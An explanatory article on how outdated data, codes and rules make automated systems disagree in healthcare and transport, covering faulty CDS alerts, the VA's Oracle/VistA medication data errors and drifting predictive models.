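# Conflicts between automated systems in medicine and transport caused by outdated data

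## What does it mean for two automated systems to disagree because one is out of date?

An automated system is software or a machine that gives advice, raises alerts or acts without a person working out each output. Several such systems often act on the same patient or the same stretch of road, track or airspace, and most store their own data about the world. If something changes and one system's data is not updated, two systems that previously agreed can contradict each other, or one can stop raising a warning that the other depends on.

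Data is outdated, or stale, if it was correct when recorded but no longer matches the world. Age alone does not make data stale. A blood group recorded thirty years ago is still right, while a list of medicines can be wrong within the hour. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, lists timeliness among the properties that data may need for a system to operate safely. It defines timely data as "as up to date as required" and adds that data that is timely for one use may not be timely for another.

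### The systems involved

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patients' data and enters orders for drugs and tests. Clinical decision support (CDS) software, which usually runs inside the EHR, matches a patient's data against stored medical knowledge and gives clinicians alerts, reminders, risk scores or recommendations. By 2017 more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had an EHR with some form of CDS, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Some CDS runs on IF-THEN rules written by people. Other CDS relies on machine learning or statistical pattern recognition (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, 2020).

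Automated vehicles often carry a high-definition (HD) map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and kerbs. People annotate these maps by hand, to the centimetre. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes keeping them current as even harder, because nobody can yet reliably detect every local change to a road. The vehicle's software also computes an account of its surroundings, called perception, from its own cameras, radar and laser scanners. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a planning module combines perception with the HD map to choose a path. If a road crew has moved a lane since the map was surveyed, the planning module receives contradictory inputs.

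### What goes out of date

In the simplest case, the outdated item is a single data value, such as a drug on a medication list, a speed limit in a map, or the last reported position of a train. Software that checks for drug allergies compares each new order with the allergies on file, so its accuracy depends on those entries. A systematic review of 69 articles, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, identifies outdated or inaccurate entries as an important problem.

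A rule can go out of date even while every patient's data is right. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid gland. The alert recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had gone a year without the test, and it identified the drug by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code became 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what followed. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert went on appearing for them. Patients who started later had the new code, and for them it never appeared. Since the alert applies only after a year of treatment, the change had no visible effect at all for the first year, and after that the number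 of alerts sank slowly as older patients came off the drug. Over the whole period the alert appeared 23,519 times, against the 33,293 that a statistical projection gave. (The same alert can appear repeatedly for one patient, so the number of patients affected was smaller than the shortfall of 9,774.)

A rule can become outdated when medical practice changes, as well as when codes change. A threshold that followed the guidelines when an analyst entered it may contradict them five years later.

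It is harder to pinpoint what is out of date in a trained model. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, while its doctors order a certain blood test only for people who already look very ill. In the training data, simply having had the test is associated with a bad outcome, so the model assigns a higher risk to anyone who has had it. Later the hospital starts running the test on everybody at admission. The model now overstates the risk for healthy patients, even though every laboratory result is accurate and current and every code is correct. An analyst cannot fix this by correcting a single entry or line, because the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. The hospital has to retrain or recalibrate the model on newer cases.

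### Faults that resemble staleness

Some data and rules were wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes 68 faulty alerts from 14 US sites, 37 of which had never worked correctly. In one case, an analyst entered the wrong lower age limit in a reminder about chlamydia screening (for example, 10 instead of 16), so it appeared for girls outside the intended age range. The other 31 alerts had worked and then failed, but not necessarily because they were out of date, since software defects and accidental edits can also break a working alert. The researchers traced 10 of the 68 malfunctions to the clearest kind of outdated rule, one that had not been updated when a new code or term came into use.

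Data can also be lost in transit, which is different from being out of date. One hospital in the same collection sent its imaging orders to an outside service, which returned advice on whether each scan was appropriate. A connection fault kept that advice from arriving for four days, and the alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to zero. No member of staff complained, but an automatic monitor caught the problem. When the lost message is an update, the receiver keeps the old value, so its data becomes outdated.

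Finally, two systems that work correctly can disagree because their designers had different goals. CDS that steers prescribers towards cheaper drugs and CDS that checks for drug interactions may favour different drugs for the same patient, even if both have perfect data. Systems with the same goal can also disagree. In *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, Dixon, Simonaitis and colleagues (2014) ran data from 405 clinic visits in Indianapolis through a local and a remote system that implemented the same 11 preventive care reminders. The remote system produced 965 reminders and the local one 889. Agreement on individual reminders ranged from 0.33 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement.

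Part of the gap came from defensible choices. For instance, the remote system searched only the past 12 months for a laboratory sign of kidney damage, while the local one set no time limit. The simplest reminder, to measure blood pressure, had the worst score. The remote system issued it at 127 visits where the local one did not. Dixon and colleagues explain that the remote system recognised only the general code for systolic pressure, while the clinics filed their readings under the code for a seated patient. This coding mismatch belongs with the faults that were present from the start.

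This experiment suggests that running both systems again with the same current data, codes and rules can show whether they disagreed because one was out of date. The disagreement will disappear if outdated information caused it, but will remain if it came from the systems' design.

### Why copies drift apart

Each system keeps its own copy of the data instead of sharing one, because the systems belong to different organisations, come from different vendors and have to keep working when the network fails. Every change then has to reach every copy, and often no one is responsible for making sure it does.

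Stopped prescriptions show how often one system can miss a change recorded in another. Until October 2017, when a prescriber at UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, recorded a stopped drug in the clinic's EHR, the pharmacy learned of it only if someone phoned, faxed or sent a note, which no rule required. UW Health then introduced CancelRx, which sends the stop order to the pharmacy's software by the same electronic route as the original prescription. In *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*, Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2022) followed 49,129 stopped prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants over the two years around the change. They counted a stop as successful if the pharmacy's software also recorded it within 72 hours. The share of successful stops immediately rose by an estimated 77.7 percentage points and stayed up for the following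 year, so most stops must have been unsuccessful before CancelRx. The study is a before-and-after comparison at one organisation, but such a large rise in the week of the switch makes another explanation unlikely.

The new channel also fails to deliver some stops. In an earlier pilot that Watterson and colleagues cite, 92.4% of stops reached the pharmacy's software. When a stop does not arrive, the pharmacy can go on dispensing the drug because its own record still lists it as active. *CancelRx Case Study* cites a 2003 study in which pharmacies later dispensed 5% of the medicines that clinics had stopped.

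Updates also travel at different speeds. An electronic stop order takes moments, a nightly file transfer takes up to a day, and a new road survey can take far longer. Parts of a single map may also differ in age. According to *SceneEdited* (2025), researchers have put much work into updating the HD map layer that holds the meaning of objects, but very little into the layer that holds their measured three-dimensional shape.

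Systems can also disagree because an identifier changes on one side only, as happened with the amiodarone alert. The update arrives on time and intact, but under a name that the receiving rule does not contain. The effect depends on where the old name appears in the rule. In the amiodarone rule, it was in the condition that triggers the alert, so the alert stopped firing. Wright and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a laboratory moved to a newer thyroid test and changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3". An alert that recommended the test for patients without a recent result could not find the new results, so it began recommending the test for people who had just had it. Mismatched medication data can cause harm on a much larger scale, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs found when it ran two record systems side by side.

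### One stopped prescription, four outcomes

In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman takes omeprazole, a drug that protects the stomach. Her doctor stops it at 09:00. System A, the clinic's prescribing software, receives this change at 09:01. System B, the pharmacy's dispensing software, receives changes only in a nightly transfer at 23:00. At 10:00 the doctor orders naproxen, a painkiller that can make the stomach bleed. Both systems use the same rule, which displays a warning if a patient over 65 is about to get naproxen without a stomach-protecting drug.

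At 10:00 system A lists omeprazole as stopped and displays the warning. System B lists omeprazole as active, so the condition for the warning is not met and none appears. The rule is sound and identical in both places, and only B's copy of the medication list is stale. (B's newest update dates from 23:00 the night before, which gives it an age of information of eleven hours, and a time-out could bar the use of data that old.)

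What the staff see depends on how the hospital has connected the two systems and on what the doctor orders.

| Circumstances at 10:00 | System A | System B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's screen displays both results | Warning | No warning | Open conflict |
| The doctor orders an antihistamine instead of naproxen | No warning | No warning | Silent conflict |
| The clinic has switched off the rule in A to spare doctors duplicate alerts | Rule switched off | No warning | A safety check fails to fire |
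| A also takes its medication list from last night's transfer | No warning | No warning | Agreement on a wrong answer |

In an open conflict, the contradiction appears on the screen. A pharmacist who sees it knows that one of the systems is wrong and can ring the doctor, even if she doesn't know which one to believe.

Both systems give the right answer about the antihistamine, because omeprazole doesn't affect it. The two lists still contradict each other, but nobody has a reason to compare them. Someone may notice the contradiction that afternoon, when the pharmacy refills the omeprazole, or the nightly transfer may remove it first.

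When the check fails to raise an alert, the conflict is also silent, but in this case the patient goes home with naproxen and nothing to protect her stomach. Staff see an empty screen dozens of times a day when an order is safe, so they cannot tell from it that the software has checked this order against the wrong list.

An error is even harder to catch when both systems give the same wrong answer, because comparing them, which exposes the other failures, turns up nothing. A careful pharmacist who compares the two systems will become more confident, since two clear results look like independent confirmation even though both come from the same old file. Only a source outside that file, such as the patient's own account of what she takes, can reveal the error.

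Stale data can also produce a needless warning. If the doctor had stopped a drug that interacts badly with naproxen, B would have warned about a combination that the patient was no longer going to take. Needless warnings annoy people, who then report them. Of the 68 faulty alerts that Wright and colleagues collected, 33 appeared when they should not have and 18 failed to appear when they should have. The figure of 18 is probably too low, because faults were most often discovered through user reports, and users were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. One of the researchers found the amiodarone fault by luck in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed, when they chose that alert as an example while demonstrating the hospital's software and it did not appear.

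## How do outdated records and alert rules produce contradictory advice in hospitals?

Veterans can use any of the hospitals and clinics that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs across the country. In June 2017 VA announced that Cerner, since bought by Oracle, would supply a new electronic health record (EHR) system to replace VistA, the department's existing one. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020 and four more sites followed in 2022, while 166 medical centres stayed on VistA. A veteran who used both kinds of site now had prescriptions in two record systems.

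### How a prescription travels from one VA system to the other

VA linked its new EHR to VistA through the Health Data Repository, a central database that collects each patient's medicines and allergies from every VA record system. Each medicine has its own number, the VA Unique Identifier. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes how the systems share prescriptions. When a clinician prescribes a drug at a site with the new EHR, the software sends the details, including the identifier, to the repository. If a doctor at a VistA site later orders another drug for the same patient, VistA retrieves the identifiers from the repository, checks the new order against them and the patient's recorded allergies, and warns the doctor about any interaction, allergy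 or duplicate.

This automatic check takes its data from the repository, so it is only as reliable as the repository's copy. Staff at VistA sites can also open a read-only viewer that displays a patient's records from both systems.

On 31 March 2023, a clinician at a VistA site prescribed a drug for a patient who had been treated at one of the new sites. VistA displayed a warning that the drug interacted with another from that site. Staff noticed that the two drugs do not interact, and later that day VA specialists found that the repository had the same identifier for different medicines.

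The error was in Oracle Health's instructions for the messages that the new EHR sends to the repository. It affected prescriptions that VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions, processed together with at least one other. Patients received the right medicines and the new EHR listed them correctly, but the repository's copy had been wrong since the Spokane hospital switched almost two and a half years earlier. A wrong identifier can suppress a real warning as well as trigger a false one, and a clinician would have seen nothing to report when a warning was suppressed.

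### Miscoded, stopped and missing drugs

While investigating the false warning, VA staff found more faults in the same data path. VistA still listed some drugs as active after clinicians had stopped them or the prescriptions had expired. Some prescriptions were missing from VistA and others appeared twice. Allergy warnings failed to appear, or appeared for the wrong drug.

Stale data caused only part of this problem. In a hypothetical case, a veteran has been getting warfarin, which slows blood clotting, from the Spokane hospital. A doctor at a VistA site now orders ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in anyone who takes warfarin.

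If the repository lists warfarin under the number of a skin cream, VistA gives no warning. A time-out would not have caught this error, because the entry was already wrong when it arrived rather than outdated, and a recent prescription could contain the same error as an old one.

Suppose the identifier is right, but the Spokane hospital stopped the warfarin last month and the repository still lists it as active. VistA then gives a needless warning because of the stale entry.

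Finally, suppose that the Spokane hospital started the warfarin last week and the prescription never reached the repository. The patient's medication list has been out of date since then, so VistA doesn't give the warning the doctor needs. A missing drug is harder to detect than a stopped drug that still appears on the list, because there is no entry whose date anyone could check.

Oracle Health corrected the miscoding on 7 April 2023, a week after the false warning. New mail-order prescriptions then carried the right identifiers, but the entries already in the repository remained miscoded. Those entries came from about 120,000 patients, about 67,000 of whom had also received care and prescriptions at VistA sites. VA asked Oracle Health to send corrected data, but its pharmacy council withdrew the request in November 2023. VA prescriptions are valid for at most a year, so the council expected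 all the miscoded entries to expire by 7 April 2024.

In effect, the council waited for the prescriptions to expire instead of transferring the data a second time, which left patients at risk for up to a year after the patch. It also assumed that the systems would treat expired prescriptions as expired, although VA already knew that some expired drugs were appearing in VistA as active.

When VA alerted its patient-safety staff in June 2023, it had no remedy for the other faults and could not tell whose data they had affected. It therefore classed every patient with a prescription or drug allergy recorded at a new site as at risk. By September 2023, about 190,000 patients had a prescription from one of these sites and 126,000 had an allergy on record there. About 68,000 were in both groups, so the data of roughly 250,000 people might be wrong. VA did not know how many of them had been harmed.

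Oracle Health had tested the connection beforehand, under a plan that VA's modernisation office drew up. The tests covered the transfer from the new EHR to the repository, but nobody checked that the data was still accurate when a clinician opened it in VistA. Looking up a few test prescriptions in VistA might have revealed some of the faults, but the testers would have had to send at least two prescriptions through the mail-order pharmacy together to catch the miscoding.

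### The missing prednisone prescription

*Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024), given to a congressional subcommittee, describes a patient who went without a vital drug because of this missing data. The patient had post-traumatic stress disorder, a traumatic brain injury and adrenal insufficiency, a condition in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. A clinician at a site with the new EHR had prescribed prednisone, a steroid that can replace cortisol. Patients who depend on prednisone can become dangerously ill without it. The patient then entered a residential rehabilitation programme at a VistA site.

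VA requires a safeguard called medication reconciliation, in which a clinician compares the medicines on record with what the patient reports taking. A pharmacist did this for this patient four days before admission, using VistA, which was missing the latest prednisone prescription. A nurse practitioner did it again on the day of admission, but the patient was unsure of all their medicines. According to VistA, the prednisone had run out at least three months earlier, so the admission orders did not include it.

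On the fifth day the patient began to behave unusually because they had gone without prednisone. They realised they needed more, but a nurse told them it was not on their medication list. The patient eventually found the active prescription on their own phone and had to go to a local emergency room for treatment.

The second reconciliation gave little extra protection because it used the same incomplete list as the first. Its only independent source was the memory of a patient with a brain injury. The conflict between the two record systems went unnoticed for more than a week, until the patient asked for prednisone. Even then, staff at first accepted the outdated list over the patient's account.

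### When the newest entry is the wrong one

An incident at VA's Columbus, Ohio, site suggests that staff could not avoid such cases by always trusting the most recent entry. The medication reconciliation screen in the new EHR had a button labelled "complete", which nurses pressed to record that they had finished. The button actually made the patient's medication order inactive, and the software did not notify the prescriber. By January 2023, nurses had unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients.

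For these patients, the older entry was correct and the newest wrongly listed the drug as inactive, so a precedence rule that always favoured the latest update would have chosen the wrong entry. Columbus retrained its staff and asked for the button to be disabled for nurses, but it was still active in August 2023.

The new EHR's own medication lists were also sometimes out of date. In May 2021 a VA safety team visited Spokane and found that a change to a patient's list of active medicines might not appear at the next appointment. VA later installed the system at four more sites. In the 11 months after Columbus switched, its staff filed 566 pharmacy safety reports, and the VA Office of Inspector General judged that usability problems, including inaccurate medication lists, contributed to 374 of them. The site's patient safety manager did not rate any of the 374 as causing major harm. This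 is somewhat reassuring, but staff can report only what they notice. The reports also came from a site with the new EHR, so they provide little evidence about unnoticed failures at VistA sites.

### Manual checks and later repairs

VA told clinicians at VistA sites that, until the data was reliable again, they should check for drug interactions by hand whenever they prescribed for someone who had been to a new site. This was slow because, as one VA leader pointed out, veterans commonly take 10 to 20 medicines or more, and each new drug has to be compared with all of them. VA did not set up a process to confirm that frontline staff had received the instructions or carried out the checks.

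VA also drafted a letter asking veterans to bring their medicines to every appointment in the original containers. The containers could have given clinicians information that was independent of both record systems and more dependable than memory. But the letter mentioned only "some issues" with how the systems communicate and did not explain the risk of harm. The plan VA circulated in August 2023 was still marked as a draft, with no release date and nobody responsible for sending the letters. In late October, a leader at Columbus told the inspectors that the site had taken no action, because it was unclear whether the plan was final.

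The VA Office of Inspector General made nine recommendations and had closed them all as implemented by August 2025. It closed the one on notifying patients in November 2024, the one on correcting the repository in February 2025 and the one on reviewing patients for harm in May 2025. The repository recommendation covered every kind of inaccurate medication data, which may explain why it stayed open for ten months after the miscoded prescriptions should have expired. The list of closures does not include the number of patients harmed or a measurement of how accurately the interaction checks now work.

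VA paused the rollout in April 2023, except at one hospital it shares with the Department of Defense, and resumed it in April 2026. As long as some sites remain on VistA, their order checks will depend on data from the new EHR. This dependence may grow before it shrinks. With 5 sites on the new system and 166 on VistA, there were 830 possible pairings of a new site with an old one. If half the sites had switched, there would be more than 7,300. Most veterans don't travel between distant hospitals, so many of these pairings would see little traffic, but total traffic should still rise and then fall in a similar way.

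### Alert rules that fall behind

Contradictory advice can also arise inside a single hospital, when an alert rule no longer matches the records it reads. The best-documented case is the amiodarone alert in Boston, which stopped appearing for new patients after the drug's code changed. Wright and colleagues place the changed code in "another system" in their paper's summary but describe it as the EHR's own internal code in their detailed account, though the failure worked the same way in either case.

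The hospital corrected the rule the day after the researchers discovered the fault. The researchers then plotted how often each of the 201 active alerts had appeared over time and looked for sudden changes. One alert, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, had disappeared for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Both conditions lacked values, so the rule could never be satisfied. The researchers estimate that 176,708 reminders failed to appear, though the same child could account for several.

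Another alert recommended starting an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on an outside service to identify which drugs were antiplatelets. After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to report that no drugs were antiplatelets. The alert then recommended antiplatelets for patients whose medication lists already included them. It appeared 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751.

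Neither fault came from outdated data, but they show that a fault that stops an alert can last much longer than one that triggers needless alerts. Doctors reported the antiplatelet alert almost immediately because it contradicted the medication list in front of them. The lead reminder was missing for more than two years, and the amiodarone alert was faulty for more than three.

To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, the researchers emailed a survey to a professional association of chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's health software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one clinical decision support malfunction, and about two-thirds had one at least every year. Eighteen reported malfunctions after changes to codes or data fields, and the same number reported them after upgrades to their electronic health record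 software. The sample was small and not representative, and people who had experienced a malfunction were probably more likely to answer. The survey therefore shows that these faults occurred at more than one hospital, but not how common they were.

The Boston hospital had also built its own EHR, while most US hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for the same problem at a 576-bed hospital in Portland, Oregon, that used software from Epic, a large EHR vendor. They examined 226 alert rules over five years. Because some rules were newer than others, they counted each month that an alert was active as one alert-month, for a total of 8,300.

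An expert inspected a graph of each alert's activity and marked 21 alerts as suspicious. The researchers confirmed four of these as malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. They explained eight as normal changes and could not classify the other nine.

Two of the four cases involved outdated rules. One concerned enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a standard form that records who is managing the patient's treatment, so it put a dummy entry for enoxaparin in the list of drugs and wrote an alert that sent anyone who chose the entry to the form. In mid-2015, during routine maintenance, the pharmacy introduced a new list that contained the real enoxaparin entry instead of the dummy. Doctors chose the real entry, which the rule did not cover, and the number of alerts fell from 60 to 100 a month to fewer than 10. The alert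 still appeared only because some doctors had saved the dummy entry in their personal lists, much as the amiodarone alert still appeared for patients who had the old code.

The other outdated rule reminded staff at a blood-cancer clinic to record each patient's height, which they need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The rule applied to patients of a particular department. In an EHR, a department is mainly a unit for scheduling and billing, and hospitals often reorganise these units. This department became inactive, and the reminder stopped appearing after March 2014.

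The remaining two malfunctions had different causes. For two winters, staff forgot to switch a flu vaccination alert back on. In the other case, someone's edit to a rule about heart medicines more than doubled its alerts, and nobody could explain why.

Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is a low rate for any single alert, but a hospital with 200 alerts accumulates 2,400 alert-months a year. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that such a hospital would find one or two malfunctions annually. The real number may be higher, since some of the nine unexplained cases could also have been malfunctions. Their method relies on a visible change in an alert's activity, so it would also miss a rule that was faulty from its first day.

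Kassakian and colleagues also tried to automate the search with control charts, which flag a count when it strays too far from its usual range. The charts worked for 154 of the 226 rules. Among those, they caught 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts but also flagged 44 that the expert considered normal. A hospital that used them would spend much of its investigation time on alerts with nothing wrong.

### Changes that begin outside the hospital's alert team

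The people who maintain alerts often don't control the systems that supply the data. Stone (2017), in *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system*, describes two cases of harmful side effects that began in such systems. In one, the alert team did not know how an outside pharmacy system categorised its data, so the cause was a misunderstanding, not outdated data. In the other, a laboratory replaced an instrument. A new instrument may report results in different units or under a different name, so a rule written for the old one can misread accurate, up-to-date results. Stone recommends that alert teams include clinical specialists who know these outside systems well.

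Unreported stock shortages can cause a similar problem. Sutton and colleagues cite a study in which experts reported that their hospital's supply of pneumococcal vaccine ran out quickly, but that nobody updated the clinical decision support software. The software could then keep recommending a vaccine that the hospital did not have. Sutton and colleagues also warn that some medication lists record only what a pharmacy dispensed. Even a complete, current list of this kind can be a poor guide to what a patient is taking, because people do not always take the drugs they collect.

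The measurements in these studies are now mostly of historical interest. The Boston hospital had already stopped using its home-built EHR when Wright and colleagues published their paper, and the Portland study covers one hospital's rules up to the mid-2010s. But the faults they describe arise from how hospitals divide up the maintenance of codes, drug lists and rules, and changing vendors does not remove that division. Later research also found problems with the lists inside rules. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collected nine cases from several organisations in which alerts misfired or failed because of how they handled a drug's route into the body. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the whole body. Most of these were mistakes made in building the rule, not the result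 of the rule becoming outdated.

Hospitals also buy some of their alert rules from outside vendors. The hospital in Portland, for example, wrote its own reminders but obtained its drug-interaction checks from vendors. If a clinic and a pharmacy use different interaction databases, one may warn about a pair of drugs while the other does not, either because one has an old edition or because the publishers weighed the same evidence differently.

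Many infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, store their own drug library with a dose limit for each medicine. Suppose a hospital lowers the limit for a sedative, and the update reaches the prescribing software and most of the pumps but misses one that is switched off in a storeroom. When a nurse later sets up that pump, it will accept a dose that the prescribing software would reject. The pump is also the last automatic check for a mistyped rate before the drug reaches the patient, and it will apply the old limit.

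## What happens when predictive models in medicine go out of date?

Unlike an alert rule, a predictive model uses a formula, often with many terms, to turn a patient's data into a probability, such as a 40% risk of dying within a month. A computer derives the formula from past patients' records. If conditions change afterwards, the formula still produces plausible numbers, but they may be wrong.

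Researchers judge these models on discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match actual rates. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In a well-calibrated model, about 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. A model can lose one quality and keep the other. If a disease becomes half as deadly for everyone, an old model may rank patients as well as before but predict twice the true risk for each of them. Calibration matters because many alerts appear when the predicted risk reaches a fixed percentage.

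### How a trained model goes out of date

A predictive model can go out of date when the patients change. During the first wave of COVID-19, alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to follow a different pattern at some hospitals, and one hospital temporarily disabled them, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Measurement and coding can also change, as when a laboratory result starts to arrive after the model has calculated its score. Treatment can improve too, so that patients who resemble those in the training data now do better than those earlier patients did.

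*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared the performance of four AI systems in routine clinical use with their results before deployment. Nobody had retrained the systems or altered their thresholds. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable loss of discrimination. Changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patient population. Workflow changes are also easier to monitor, because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day but may wait months to learn which predictions were right. The study covers one organisation and measures the systems' performance, not patient outcomes.

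VA runs a much larger model, the Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. VA trained the version studied here on 2016 data and deployed it in 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans a year and looked at the tenth with the highest risk. In the first year, 18.3% of this group went into hospital or died within 90 days. For scores from the end of 2020, the figure was 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic.

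Almost all of this decline occurred because the outcome became less common, not because the model got worse at ranking veterans. The model always flags about a tenth of veterans, but the share of all veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period. In both years the flagged tenth included about 48% of the veterans who had the outcome. If that proportion had stayed exactly the same, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. The outcome may have become less common because the pandemic kept people out of hospital. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs whose distribution had shifted markedly, including office visits and hospital admissions, but removing them and retraining the model did not reduce the drift. The errors also affect other VA work, since several offices use the high-risk group to track whether the sickest veterans receive palliative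 care.

An old predictive model can still be accurate if it is given current patient data. Scotland uses a score called SPARRA to estimate each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a test in which researchers trained a model on data up to May 2014 and applied it repeatedly until 2017. With fresh patient data each time, the model performed as well at the end as at the start. When the researchers instead kept each patient's original score, accuracy gradually declined because people had grown older and developed new illnesses.

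### When two versions disagree about the same patient

SPARRA scores estimate a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission. Public Health Scotland calculates them every month for about 80% of the country's residents, according to *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the website of the Vallejos Group, a research team that worked on the score. Version 3 dates from 2012, and its formula stayed fixed for over a decade. Researchers developed version 4 from the records of about 5.8 million people, with more detail about past diagnoses and prescriptions. The two versions can therefore give the same patient different risks, even when both use the same up-to-date records.

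Different versions of a model can also be in use at the same time. In a circular about version 2.0 of ASSIGN, a heart-risk score, the Scottish Government acknowledged that it would be preferable for all general practices to switch together. This suggests that some practices would switch later than others. If so, a patient who moved between practices could suddenly appear to have a different risk.

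SPARRA's developers found a reason not to assume that the newer version is right when two versions disagree. General practitioners (GPs) could already see version 3 scores while the training data for version 4 was being collected. If a risk factor produced a high score and GPs responded with extra care, some of those patients avoided an emergency admission, and the risk factor would look less dangerous in the version 4 data than it is.

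### How a successful alert misleads the next model

In an invented example, a hospital has 100 similar high-risk patients each year, 40 of whom would die without extra treatment. It trains a model on their records, and the model correctly gives each of them a 40% risk. The model alerts doctors to any risk above 30%, so they treat all 100 patients, and deaths fall from 40 to 20. The hospital then trains a new model on that year's records, so the new model gives such patients a 20% risk.

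If the hospital runs both models on the next patient of this kind, only the old one produces an alert. The new model correctly predicts how often these patients die when doctors respond to alerts, but it is wrong about their risk without treatment, which the doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat.

The table shows what happens if the hospital replaces its model each year and trains the replacement only on the latest year's records.

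| Year | Risk from the model in use | Alert at 30%? | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model | No | 40 |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 3 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 20 |

In year 3, patients lose their protection because the model of year 2 worked.

Suppose instead that the alerts had no effect in year 2, but the hospital gave everyone a new drug that halved the deaths. The records would again contain 20 deaths per 100 patients, and the new model would still give a risk of 20%. This time the new model would be right and the old one out of date. The patients' characteristics and outcomes are the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell from them which model is right. It also needs to know who had an alert and what the doctors did in response. A precedence rule that favoured the latest model would fail in the first case, just as one that favoured the latest entry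 would have failed for the cancelled drug orders in Columbus.

SPARRA's developers proposed giving GPs whichever of the two scores was higher. In the example, this would preserve the 40% risk and the alert. Some scores would be too high, particularly where treatment really has improved. The developers estimated that the combined score would be slightly less accurate than version 4 alone, which they considered acceptable to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. They were warning of a hazard they had foreseen and did not report that it had harmed patients.

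A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure a 9% chance. They don't get ECMO, so they die, and a retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Both estimates fall below the cutoff, so neither comparing the models nor a routine accuracy check would expose the error. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* demonstrates that a model can harm patients after deployment while still discriminating well between those with good and bad outcomes, and that a loss of discrimination may even be a sign of benefit.

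### Simulations of models that interact

Akhil Vaid and colleagues tried to measure these effects in a simulation that *Annals of Internal Medicine* published in October 2023. They used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days, and the researchers simulated how the records would change if doctors acted on the predictions.

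In one scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it on the altered records. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the model still had to identify 90% of the patients who would die. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. The hospital would have caught as many dying patients as before, but with more false alarms.

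In another scenario, the hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury and later built one to predict death. Using the kidney model had prevented some injuries that would have led to deaths, which altered the data for the mortality model. That model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

The researchers also simulated running both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If both models calculate a risk at 08:00 and a doctor acts on the kidney prediction at 09:00, the 08:00 risk of death describes a patient who had not yet received that treatment. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that the remedy is to gather fresh data and predict again, which can be costly or impractical. Having predictions expire after a set number of hours would be a crude substitute, because it is the treatment that makes them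 outdated.

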